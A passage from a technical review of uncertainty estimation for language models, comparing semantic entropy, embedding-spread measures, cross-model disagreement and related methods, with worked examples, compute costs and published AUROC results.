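This is a real posterior, but it is over which prompt is best. Suppose one of two prompts gives the correct labels a log-probability 0.03 higher per example. With 100 examples the difference is 3, and the weights are 95% and 5%. With 300, the better prompt has more than 99.9% of the weight, so the ensemble is almost a single prompt, although the model has learned nothing new about the task. Tonolini and colleagues claim only that BayesPE approximates a Bayesian input layer, which is a fair description. They tested it on classification, so its value for free text is still an open question. *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues, 2025) also treats prompts as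 the parameters of a statistical model and uses a small training set to learn about them.

#### What should count as epistemic?

Almost anything that affects the output can replace $\theta$. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025) varies the decoding strategy, the rule for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, and calls the variance between strategies epistemic. By this measure, epistemic uncertainty made up 65% to 72% of the total in creative writing for two base models and 39% to 51% for models trained to follow instructions. But users choose the decoding strategy, so this variance is a poor measure of what a model has failed to learn.

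Nguyen-Hien and colleagues propose a consistent rule that uncertainty is epistemic relative to an experiment if the experiment can reduce it. Varying the parameters or the prompt template then measures uncertainty about whichever was varied. They use the rule to criticise a study that varied the worked examples in a prompt and called the resulting uncertainty aleatoric, although choosing better examples would reduce it. The "epistemic shares" reported in two papers may therefore measure unrelated things.

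### Different language models as an ensemble

Companies have already trained many language models, and Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, use five of them, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as a ready-made ensemble. Let $m$ be the mean embedding of the model under test and $\bar m$ the average of the means of the comparison models. With embeddings of length 1, their three scores are

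$$\mathrm{AU} = 1 - \|m\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{TU} = 1 - m \cdot \bar m, \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{TU} - \mathrm{AU}$$

AU, the "aleatoric" score, is the variance $V$ of the tested model's outputs. TU, the "total" score, is 1 minus the average cosine between its outputs and those of the other models. If the tested model always answers A and the others always answer B, AU is 0 and TU is 1, so TU reveals a confident mistake that the model's own samples would not show.

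EU has the same form as Gruber and Buettner's estimator, similarity within models minus similarity between models, but it uses the self-similarity of only one model, so it can be negative. If the other models always answer B and the tested model answers B 60% of the time, AU is 0.48, TU is 0.40 and EU is -0.08. If the tested model answers B half the time, EU is exactly 0, although its distribution differs from theirs. The models can therefore disagree when EU is zero, contrary to one statement in the paper's appendix. Averaging EU over all the models, with each one tested against the others, removes the problem and gives Gruber and Buettner's variance.

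For embeddings of length 1, the expected squared distance between a model's output and a reference output is $2 - 2\,m \cdot m_Q$. TU can be interpreted more simply as half of this distance, with the other models' outputs used in place of the reference outputs.

Hamidieh and colleagues compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five, so both scores used the same number of samples. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the results were:

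| Model under test | Share of answers right | AUROC of AU | AUROC of TU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.546 | 0.700 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.548 | 0.736 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.483 | 0.679 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.58 | 0.719 | 0.814 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 0.58 | 0.615 | 0.736 |

Over all models and ten datasets together, the gain was smaller, from 0.707 to 0.746. The gains on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, and on German-to-English translation were nearly as large as on HotpotQA. But those two results are weaker evidence than the HotpotQA result, because each dataset contributed only 100 prompts and the models got more than 90% of them right on CoQA and translation, which left between three and nine wrong answers per model.

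The other models can be less accurate than the model they are meant to check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama was right most often of the five models (69%), and adding the others reduced its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On TriviaQA, however, the comparison still helped when the tested model was larger and stronger than all the others. The method works best when models tend to get the same questions right and give different wrong answers. It works less well when a question has several acceptable answers, since models can then differ without any of them being wrong.

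Models from different companies differ in training data and design as well as in their random start, so a collection of them is not a sample from any model's posterior. They are more varied than copies of one model, which is an advantage, but the choice of models affects the score. Hamidieh and colleagues want the set to cover the plausible answers, avoid near-copies and weight each model by its credibility. They warn that models with similar training data can share errors, and that their agreement then makes the uncertainty look too low.

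Small models trained to imitate the target take less compute to run. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses models with 1 billion parameters to check one with 8 billion. It measures how much the small models disagree and how far their average is from the target's prediction. Unless the small models learn from different views of the data, they all converge on the target's average prediction and their disagreement disappears. The distance between their average and the target's prediction can reveal where they fail to imitate the target, but not errors they learned from it.

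## How does clustering by meaning work, and what does each method cost?

Unlike embedding spread, which measures how much outputs differ in meaning, semantic entropy treats any two outputs as either equal in meaning or not. It sorts the sampled outputs into clusters of equal meaning and then uses only each cluster's share. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in 2023, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. OATML, the Oxford research group behind both papers, also published a summary, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The group aims to detect confabulations, which are made-up answers that change when someone asks the same question again.

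### Semantic entropy step by step

The discrete version needs only the text of the outputs:

1. Sample several answers to one question. OATML considers about five enough.
2. Ask an entailment model whether one answer follows from another, in both directions. If both follow, the two answers belong to the same cluster.
3. Give each cluster a share $p_c$, the fraction of the answers that fall into it.
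4. Take the entropy of the shares:

$$\mathrm{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. In the example, where five answers split four to one, the entropy is $0.8 \times 0.223 + 0.2 \times 1.609$, or 0.50 nats. It would be 0 if all five agreed and 1.61 if all five differed.

The second step requires entailment in both directions because one answer may be more specific than another. "Queen Elizabeth II" implies "Queen Elizabeth", but not the reverse. The entailment model reads the question along with each answer because context can affect whether two answers mean the same thing. *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho) gives the example of two replies to a question about measuring the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. "I'm not an astronomer" and "You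 should consult a cosmology textbook" have different meanings on their own, but as replies they both admit ignorance.

To save work, the usual procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. This is reliable only if two answers that match a third also match each other. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that an entailment model's judgements don't always meet this condition. When they don't, the entropy can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the model matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster, and the entropy is 0. If A comes first, B joins its cluster but C starts a new one, and the entropy is 0.64.

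#### Counts or probabilities

The original version uses the model's token probabilities. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, usually after correcting for length, and divides by the total over all clusters. Park and Cho call this a biased estimate of the cluster's probability. It double counts in the same way as the weighted Radial Dispersion Score. For two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, sampled in a four-to-one ratio, the double counting lowers the entropy from 0.50 to 0.22. Counting each distinct answer only once avoids the problem.

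In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues tested both versions on 60 combinations of a model and a dataset. The version with counts had the higher AUROC in 70% of them. The version with probabilities did better in 85% when measured by the average accuracy of the remaining answers as one rejects more and more uncertain ones. But the differences were tiny, never more than 0.01 in AUROC for the two largest models, so users who can't see token probabilities lose very little.

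### What the yes-or-no judgement loses and gains

Semantic entropy depends on each cluster's share of the answers and does not account for how far apart the clusters are in meaning. The two descriptions of mitochondria from earlier had a cosine of 0.974, yet the entailment model classified them as not equivalent. If a model gave the first wording four times and the second once, the semantic entropy would be 0.50 nats, the same as if the fifth answer had been about volcanoes, while SEU would be 0.01.

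Grewal and colleagues list two more such pairs. Two sentences about ice melting and then boiling have a cosine of 0.893. Two about mammals being warm-blooded and having hair, one of which adds only "like humans and dogs", have a cosine of 0.927. The entailment model rejected both pairs. OATML reports a similar failure: answers with a full date and answers with only the year landed in different clusters, so a consistent model looked uncertain. Clustering can also group answers that differ in meaning. When asked what encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" and "central nervous system", and the clustering step treated the two as equivalent although only the first is right.

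The strict judgement has an advantage when answers look alike and contradict each other. Suppose half of a model's answers say that a treaty was signed in 1918 and half say 1919. The sentences differ by one digit, so an encoder might well give them a cosine of 0.95. The variance $V$ of an even split is half of one minus the cosine:

| Even split between | Cosine | $V$ | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
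| The two sentences about ice | 0.893 | 0.054 | 0.69 |
| The two sentences about mammals | 0.927 | 0.037 | 0.69 |
| "1918" and "1919" | 0.95 (assumed) | 0.025 | 0.69 |

The spread ranks the contradictory pair as the most certain of the three. Semantic entropy detects the contradiction, but with the entailment model that Grewal and colleagues used, it gives the two harmless pairs the same score. A better model could separate them. OATML also uses a general-purpose language model for this step and found that judging whether two answers match is generally much easier for it than answering the original question.

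### Von Neumann entropy

Nikitin and colleagues object that semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" just as strongly as it separates "apple" from "house". Their replacement comes from quantum physics. Start with an $N \times N$ table of similarities in which every output has a similarity of 1 with itself, and divide the table by $N$. If the similarities come from a kernel, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities. The von Neumann entropy is their ordinary entropy:

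$$\mathrm{VNE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

This equals discrete semantic entropy when similarity is 1 within clusters and 0 between them. The similarity table then consists of square blocks of ones, one per cluster. The block for a cluster of $n$ answers has a single nonzero eigenvalue, $n$, and dividing it by the total number of answers, $N$, gives the cluster's share.

In the five-answer example with cosines as similarities, there are two nonzero eigenvalues. If the odd answer has a cosine of $c$ with the others, they are

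$$\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 0.64\,(1-c^2)}\right)$$

| Cosine of the odd answer | Eigenvalues | Von Neumann entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 and 0.200 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 and 0.139 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.969 and 0.031 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.974 | 0.992 and 0.008 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes that the entailment model keeps the odd answer separate.

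Von Neumann entropy uses eigenvalues, as the log-determinant measures do, but handles near-duplicates much better because $\lambda \log \lambda$ goes to zero as the eigenvalue $\lambda$ does. Five answers with pairwise cosines of 0.999 have a von Neumann entropy of only 0.008. It still responds to small differences in many directions. If all pairs have a cosine of 0.85, the entropy is 0.53, higher than the 0.40 for a set with one outlier at 0.5. SEU ranks these two sets in the opposite order.

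The formula contains $c^2$, so a cosine of -1 counts as perfect agreement. Kernel Language Entropy avoids the issue by using no negative similarities.

#### How Kernel Language Entropy measures similarity

Nikitin and colleagues measure similarity with an entailment model and leave kernels on embeddings to future work. They link every pair of answers with a weight, which sums a score for each direction. The score is 1 if the model classifies one answer as following from the other, 0.5 if it classifies them as neutral and 0 if it classifies them as contradictory, so weights range from 0 to 2.

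The weights then go into a heat kernel. One can picture heat starting at one answer and flowing along the links for a time $t$. The similarity of two answers is the amount that has reached the second one, rescaled so that each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. For just two answers with a link of weight $w$, the result is $\tanh(wt)$. At $t = 0.5$ this gives:

| Judgement in both directions | Weight | Similarity | Von Neumann entropy |
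|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Neutral | 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The order is sensible, although two equivalent answers do not get an entropy of zero. A longer time $t$ brings their entropy closer to zero, but it also lowers the entropy of neutral answers, until the two cases can't be told apart. Nikitin and colleagues chose $t$ by plotting the entropy for graphs with more and more links and avoiding values at which the entropy collapses. This worked about as well as tuning $t$ on 100 labelled questions per dataset.

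The heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of the 60 combinations. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.87 on biomedical questions and from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. It fell from 0.78 to 0.76 for Falcon 40B Instruct on Natural Questions.

A later study, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025), tested six models on the same five datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the heat-kernel version did no better than discrete semantic entropy on any of the six models. A second version, which also uses token probabilities, beat semantic entropy on all six, but only by about 0.01. The two studies used mostly different models. They also judged answers differently, as the earlier study used a language model and the later one measured word overlap with the reference output. The large gains in the first study may therefore depend on its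 setup.

### Semantic Density scores each answer

Semantic entropy gives a question one score, even if the model's answers to it range from good to absurd. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score one answer at a time. They compare the answer $y$ with a set of different reference answers $y_i$, each weighted by its probability $p_i$ under the model:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, K(y, y_i)}{\sum_i p_i}$$

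The similarity $K$ is the entailment model's probability of "entailment" plus half its probability of "neutral". Suppose the generative model gives two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the entailment model assigns probability 1 to "contradiction" between them, their densities are 0.8 and 0.2. If it assigns probability 1 to "neutral", their densities are 0.9 and 0.6.

Qiu and Miikkulainen define $K$ as 1 minus a squared distance between vectors of length ½, which equals $(1 + \cos)/2$. If those vectors were embeddings, Semantic Density would rank the answers to one question by their average cosine to the references, which is nearly the same formula as the single-output score described earlier. Weighting by probability doesn't double count here, because each reference answer appears only once.

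They chose an entailment model because they thought most encoders measure similarity poorly and can't treat the question as context for the answer. An encoder can embed the question and answer together, but part of the embedding then represents the question.

Semantic Density had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of seven language models and four datasets. On TriviaQA it scored between 0.83 and 0.87, compared with 0.66 to 0.69 for semantic entropy. However, the main test put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. Each question had up to ten different answers to score, and semantic entropy gives only one score per question, so it can't rank those answers against each other. The answers also came from a search for diverse outputs, so their frequencies don't reflect the model's distribution. In a second test, Qiu and Miikkulainen avoided the first problem by comparing the methods separately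 on the first answer from the search, the second, and so on. Semantic Density still did consistently better.

### Pairwise similarity without clusters

Clusters become less informative as answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the number of clusters they form on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Longer answers contain more details that can differ, so they are less often strictly equivalent. When ten answers form ten clusters, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 regardless of their content.

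Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman propose Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), which works directly with a similarity $f$ between answers:

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(i,j)/\tau}$$

When $\tau$ is small, the inner sum for each answer depends mostly on the answers most similar to it. When $\tau$ is large, $e^{f/\tau}$ is close to $1 + f/\tau$, and the whole expression is approximately $-\log N - \bar f/\tau$, where $\bar f$ is the average similarity over all pairs, including each answer with itself. If $f$ is the cosine, $\bar f$ equals $\|m\|^2$, so SNNE with a large $\tau$ ranks inputs as $V$ does.

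Averaged over the five question-answering datasets, SNNE's advantage over discrete semantic entropy was larger for the two models with the longer answers:

| Model | Average answer (words) | Discrete semantic entropy | SNNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.3 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.9 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

For summaries, the comparison used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as one discards the most uncertain outputs first. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. With quality measured by an embedding-based comparison to the reference summary, SNNE scored 0.64 and discrete semantic entropy 0.37.

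Despite its name, the version of SNNE used for these results compares words, with ROUGE-L, a score of word overlap, as its $f$. With an encoder or an entailment model instead, the ratio for summaries fell to 0.56 or 0.57. For translation, the three choices of $f$ gave nearly equal results.

The emphasis on near neighbours also seems to add little, because changing $\tau$ from 0.1 to 100 moved the AUROC by at most 0.006. At $\tau = 100$, the score is practically an average of pairwise overlaps. Yet a baseline that is supposed to compute the same average scored only 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 for Phi-3-mini, against 0.83 for SNNE on both. The gap probably comes from some difference in software or settings, because the formulas can't explain it.

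### Counting the cost

For ten sampled outputs, the methods need the following runs of a second model:

| Method | Runs |
|---|---|
| SEU or $V$ | 10 of an encoder |
| Semantic entropy, all answers match | 18 of an entailment model |
| Semantic entropy, all answers differ | 90 of an entailment model |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 90 of an entailment model |
| Semantic Density, for one answer | 10 or 20 of an entailment model |
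| SNNE with word overlap | None |

If ten answers all share one meaning, the entailment model runs 18 times, because each of the nine answers after the first is compared with the single existing cluster in both directions. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs and 90 runs. With twenty answers, the encoder runs 20 times and the entailment model between 38 and 380 times. The entailment counts can be lower in practice, because exact copies need no comparison and a pair that fails in the first direction doesn't need to be tested in the second.

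Kernel Language Entropy requires finding eigenvalues, and the work this takes grows as $N^3$, where $N$ is the number of outputs. For ten outputs, that is on the order of a thousand operations, while a language model needs billions for one token. Nikitin and colleagues rightly call this part of the computation negligible, although *Beyond Semantic Entropy* calls the method impractical on a large scale because of it.

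How much the runs matter depends on the size of the generator. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token that it reads or writes. Qiu and Miikkulainen put their entailment model at 1.5 billion parameters. The table assumes that size, an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters, and answers much longer than the question. It gives the extra work as a share of the work of generating the ten answers:

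| Extra work | Generator with 8 billion parameters | Generator with 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 encoder runs | 4% | 0.4% |
| 18 entailment runs | 68% | 8% |
| 90 entailment runs | 338% | 39% |

Embedding the outputs takes almost no compute in either column. Qiu and Miikkulainen state that generation takes most of the compute, which is true for a large generator but not for a small one whose answers all differ. Entailment's share is even higher when answers are short, because each run also includes the question. Using a general-purpose language model as the judge takes the most compute. It would process 180 answers' worth of text to compare ten different answers in both directions.

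Generation is much more clearly the bottleneck in waiting time. A language model writes one token after another, so ten answers of 200 tokens need 200 successive passes through the large model, even if it writes all ten in parallel. The entailment model reads a pair of answers in a single pass, and the comparisons can also run in parallel. Longer answers need more successive passes to generate, but each comparison still takes one.

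OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times the compute of a plain answer. With five samples plus the answer itself, that means comparing meanings takes about as much compute as generating four answers.

The temperature can matter more than the number of samples. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* gives these AUROCs for SNNE with Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD:

| Temperature | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
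|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Five answers at temperature 1 did better than twenty at either of the other settings.

### Replacing random samples with beam search

Many samples are wasted because they repeat earlier answers. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers at a time and found that 30% to 50% were duplicates when the answer was two to four tokens long. Instead of sampling, they use beam search, which keeps the $M$ most probable partial texts at each step and ends with $M$ different outputs and their probabilities.

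Beam outputs need to be weighted by probability because they are the most probable outputs, not random draws. In one of the paper's illustrations, five beams have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.5, unweighted SEU would be 0.5, although the model is nearly certain. The expected value of 1 minus the cosine similarity for two random draws from the model is 0.09.

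Fadeeva and colleagues mainly study the average dissimilarity between the answer a user receives and the alternatives. Estimating this average from $M$ random samples gives a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity. Beam search has no random error but misses every output outside the beams. If the beams hold a share $B$ of the probability, its error is $(1 - B)$ times the difference in average dissimilarity between outputs inside and outside the beams. Beam search is more accurate when this error is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$.

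The paper also gives a simpler condition, claiming that beam search is always more accurate than random sampling when $B$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or 0.842 for ten beams. This is wrong because it replaces $\sigma$ with its largest possible value, ½, when only the smallest would be safe. Suppose ten beams hold 90% of the probability and all agree with the answer, while the remaining 10% is completely dissimilar. Beam search then has an error of 0.10, while ten random samples have a typical error of 0.095, since $\sigma$ is 0.3.

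The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than the guarantee is. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, beam search raised the prediction-rejection ratio of the dissimilarity score for all six models, for example from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio fell in some individual cases, such as from 0.549 to 0.413 for the instruction-trained Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA. With the base version of Gemma, semantic entropy improved from 0.401 to 0.472, but the average dissimilarity over all pairs, the score in the study most similar to SEU, barely changed (0.469 and 0.467).

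About five beams were enough on TriviaQA and two on a multiple-choice test. The advantage became negligible for answers of about seven tokens or more, which rarely repeat word for word. The uncertainty estimate needs no extra generation only if the system already uses beam search to answer. Otherwise, ten beams take about as much generation as ten samples.

Qiu and Miikkulainen also use a form of beam search that favours diverse outputs. In most of their tests, four reference answers did nearly as well as ten.

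### Steering samples away from earlier ones

Park and Cho keep random sampling but push each new output away from the meanings already found. Before the model picks a token, they lower the log-probability of each candidate:

$$\log \tilde q = \log p - \lambda \max_s E(s)$$

$E(s)$ is the entailment model's estimate of how well the unfinished text matches an earlier output $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the steering. Since entailment models are designed for complete sentences, Park and Cho retrained about 0.3% of one model's parameters on truncated text. To correct for the steering, they weighted each output by $p/q$, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

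With 16 outputs per question, the AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on CoQA and from 0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it rose only from 0.88 to 0.89.

Steering produces more clusters, but some are useless. Eight ordinary answers on how to measure the Hubble constant covered two methods. Eight steered answers formed seven clusters. One was a new valid method, and four were nonsense, including "Find the word answer (WA). I think. Haha". The correction should give such outputs little weight because they are improbable under the original model.

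The method needs fewer samples but probably doesn't save compute. It generates outputs one after another, so the time grows in proportion to their number. The entailment model also compares every candidate token with every earlier output. For 16 outputs of 20 tokens with ten candidates at each step, that takes 48,000 entailment runs, while clustering the 16 outputs takes at most 240. Park and Cho gave every sampling method the same number of outputs, so their results don't show whether ordinary sampling would match this method with the same compute.

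### Allowing for meanings not yet sampled

Estimates of semantic entropy from small samples are too low on average, because small samples often miss rare meanings. SEU does not have this bias. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the true semantic entropy is 0.50, but the discrete estimate averages 0.38 with five samples and 0.44 with ten.

Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use the model's probabilities to estimate the total probability of the answers that were not sampled. In their example, the model is asked whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for, and five sampled answers form four clusters: George VI, Queen Elizabeth II, "Queen Elizabeth" and Edward VIII. The sampled answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and only 0.4 in the other. Semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both, because it rescales the clusters' probabilities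 to add up to 1.

Their method, Evidential Semantic Entropy, leaves the probabilities as they are and divides the missing part equally among all the possibilities, including "some other answer". It also uses one-way entailment. "Queen Elizabeth" could mean Elizabeth II or another Elizabeth, so its probability is split between the two. That makes five possibilities in all:

| Possibility | Total probability 0.8 | Total probability 0.4 |
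|---|---|---|
| George VI | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Elizabeth II | 0.19 | 0.195 |
| Another Elizabeth | 0.09 | 0.145 |
| Edward VIII | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Some other answer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.27 | 1.52 |

In the first scenario, for example, George VI gets a probability of 0.5 from the samples plus a fifth of the missing 0.2. The entropy is now higher when the samples miss more of the distribution.

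Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues report that the method outperformed seven others when given five short answers per question. It needs token probabilities but no extra samples. It is unlikely to work for long outputs, because any particular long text has a tiny probability. Almost all the probability would therefore count as missing, even for a model that always expresses the same meaning.

### Predicting the spread without sampling

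Estimating uncertainty while the model generates a single answer saves the most computation. Grewal and colleagues call their version amortised SEU because it moves computation into training. A small network takes the language model's internal state as input and produces a normal distribution over vectors. Training adjusts both models so that a vector drawn from this distribution can be used to reconstruct the embedding of the whole text. During generation, the method draws several vectors at each token and averages their pairwise cosine similarities. The score is 1 minus the median of these averages over the answer, with a correction for length.

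They trained three language models this way on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of short questions. Amortised SEU did better than the length-corrected log-probability of the answer in all six cases. It was generally less accurate than SEU with five samples, though it came close for Mistral 7B. Amortised SEU doesn't measure quite the same thing as SEU, because the width of the bell curve reflects how well the network can predict the embedding of one text, which need not match how much the model's outputs would vary.

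In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) train probes, small predictors that estimate semantic entropy directly from a language model's hidden layers. This still requires sampling and clustering answers to create the training examples, but only once. A probe also learns from any mistakes in the clustering, so pairs like the two mitochondria sentences would train it to predict uncertainty where there is none.

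## Which predicts wrong answers better, embedding spread or clustering?

Of the four studies that address this question most directly, three found that embedding spread predicts wrong answers better than semantic entropy does. The fourth, from 2026, found that semantic entropy did better on most text questions.

| Study | Measure of spread | Language models | Encoder for text | Higher AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
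| Gruber and Buettner | Kernel entropy | OPT, several sizes | e5-small-v2 | Spread, almost always |
| Grewal and colleagues | SEU | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini | Sentence-BERT | Spread, or level |
| Nguyen and colleagues | $V$ and RDS | Falcon3 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Spread, on average |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | DCU | LLaMA-2 7B, Mistral 7B, Falcon 7B | e5-large-v2 | Semantic entropy, in six of nine text settings |

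### Two comparisons from 2024

Gruber and Buettner tested kernel entropy on OPT, an early family of open language models, in every size except 30 billion parameters. They used 7,983 questions from CoQA and 17,943 from TriviaQA. They compared it with semantic entropy, two entropies based on token probabilities, the average word overlap between answers, and the model's estimate of whether its answer was true. Kernel entropy had the highest AUROC in almost all cases. Cosine similarity gave similar results to the RBF kernel, so the finding should carry over to SEU. A kernel that compares word sequences without an encoder did worse than the embeddings but still clearly beat plain word overlap. The test was large, but OPT models are weak by current standards, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

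Grewal and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.5. SEU matched or beat semantic entropy for all three models on TriviaQA, NQ Open (questions that people typed into Google) and Flan QA, another set of short questions. For NQ Open, they also report how well each score works as a rule for accepting answers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the rule accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. They chose the cut-off that makes the difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, as large as possible:

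| Model | SEU: true / false positives | Semantic entropy: true / false positives | J, SEU | J, semantic entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 / 0.261 | 0.654 / 0.166 | 0.516 | 0.489 | 0.027 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.757 / 0.220 | 0.667 / 0.174 | 0.537 | 0.494 | 0.044 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.735 / 0.329 | 0.557 / 0.226 | 0.406 | 0.331 | 0.075 |

SEU accepts 9 to 18 percentage points more of the correct answers than semantic entropy does, which Grewal and colleagues take as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. But SEU also accepts 5 to 10 points more of the wrong answers, and a more lenient cut-off would raise both rates for any score. The margin in J is a fairer comparison, and it is small. An accept-or-reject rule has an AUROC of $(1+J)/2$, so the three margins correspond to AUROC differences of about 0.014, 0.022 and 0.037.

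A cautious user might even prefer semantic entropy at these cut-offs. If Llama gave 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, SEU would accept 78 correct and 26 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers would be correct. Semantic entropy would accept 65 correct and 17 wrong ones, so about 80% would be correct.

### The 2026 comparison

Chattopadhyay and colleagues took 300 questions from each of three text datasets, TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, and sampled ten answers to every question. They also used 150 questions with pictures from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The ± figures are half the width of a 95% confidence interval:

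| Questions | Model | Share right | AUROC, DCU | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaMA-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.71 ± 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral | 0.40 | 0.56 ± 0.07 | 0.67 ± 0.06 |
| TriviaQA | Falcon | 0.56 | 0.68 ± 0.06 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| SQuAD | LLaMA-2 | 0.91 | 0.67 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
| SQuAD | Mistral | 0.87 | 0.75 ± 0.07 | 0.82 ± 0.07 |
| SQuAD | Falcon | 0.82 | 0.72 ± 0.07 | 0.66 ± 0.08 |
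| NQ-Open | LLaMA-2 | 0.18 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.62 ± 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | Mistral | 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.08 |
| NQ-Open | Falcon | 0.31 | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |
| ScienceQA | Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.56 ± 0.09 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA 1.5 7B | 0.59 | 0.67 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |

Semantic entropy led in six of the nine text settings, with an average AUROC of 0.69 against 0.66 for DCU. DCU led on the picture questions with both models.

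The paper first describes the differences in the text results as within the confidence intervals, then contradicts this a paragraph later by calling them robust and "not driven by sampling noise". The intervals overlap in all nine text settings, but a difference can be real even when the intervals overlap. A better rough check treats the two AUROCs as independent and combines their errors. For LLaMA-2 on TriviaQA, the difference is 0.10 and its margin of error is $\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.06^2}$, or 0.09. Only three of the eleven differences exceed their margin of error: semantic entropy's lead with LLaMA-2 and Mistral on TriviaQA, and DCU's lead with LLaVA. Because both scores come from the same questions, resampling the difference itself would have been a more precise test.

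Semantic entropy's result on the picture questions probably has more to do with the prompt than with the pictures. The prompt asked the model to state an option, give its reasoning and contrast the option with the wrong ones. Ten such answers will rarely all follow from one another, so most should land in clusters of their own. Semantic entropy is then nearly the same for every question, and its AUROC must be close to 0.5, as it was. The marking may also have favored DCU, because both used CLIP embeddings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues embedded each model's first answer with CLIP and counted it as choosing the option with the nearest embedding.

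### The formula cannot explain the disagreement

SEU and DCU rank inputs identically when the encoder and the number of samples are fixed, so the opposite results must come from differences in the encoders, the language models, the sampling or the grading of answers.

The encoder probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. Gruber and Buettner used a smaller encoder than Nguyen and colleagues did, from the same e5 family, and found that spread predicted wrong answers better than clustering. When Nguyen and colleagues tried two larger encoders, the AUROCs of $V$ and RDS fell by only about two points on difficult science questions. The entailment model is even less likely to be the cause, since both studies clustered answers with a large DeBERTa model.

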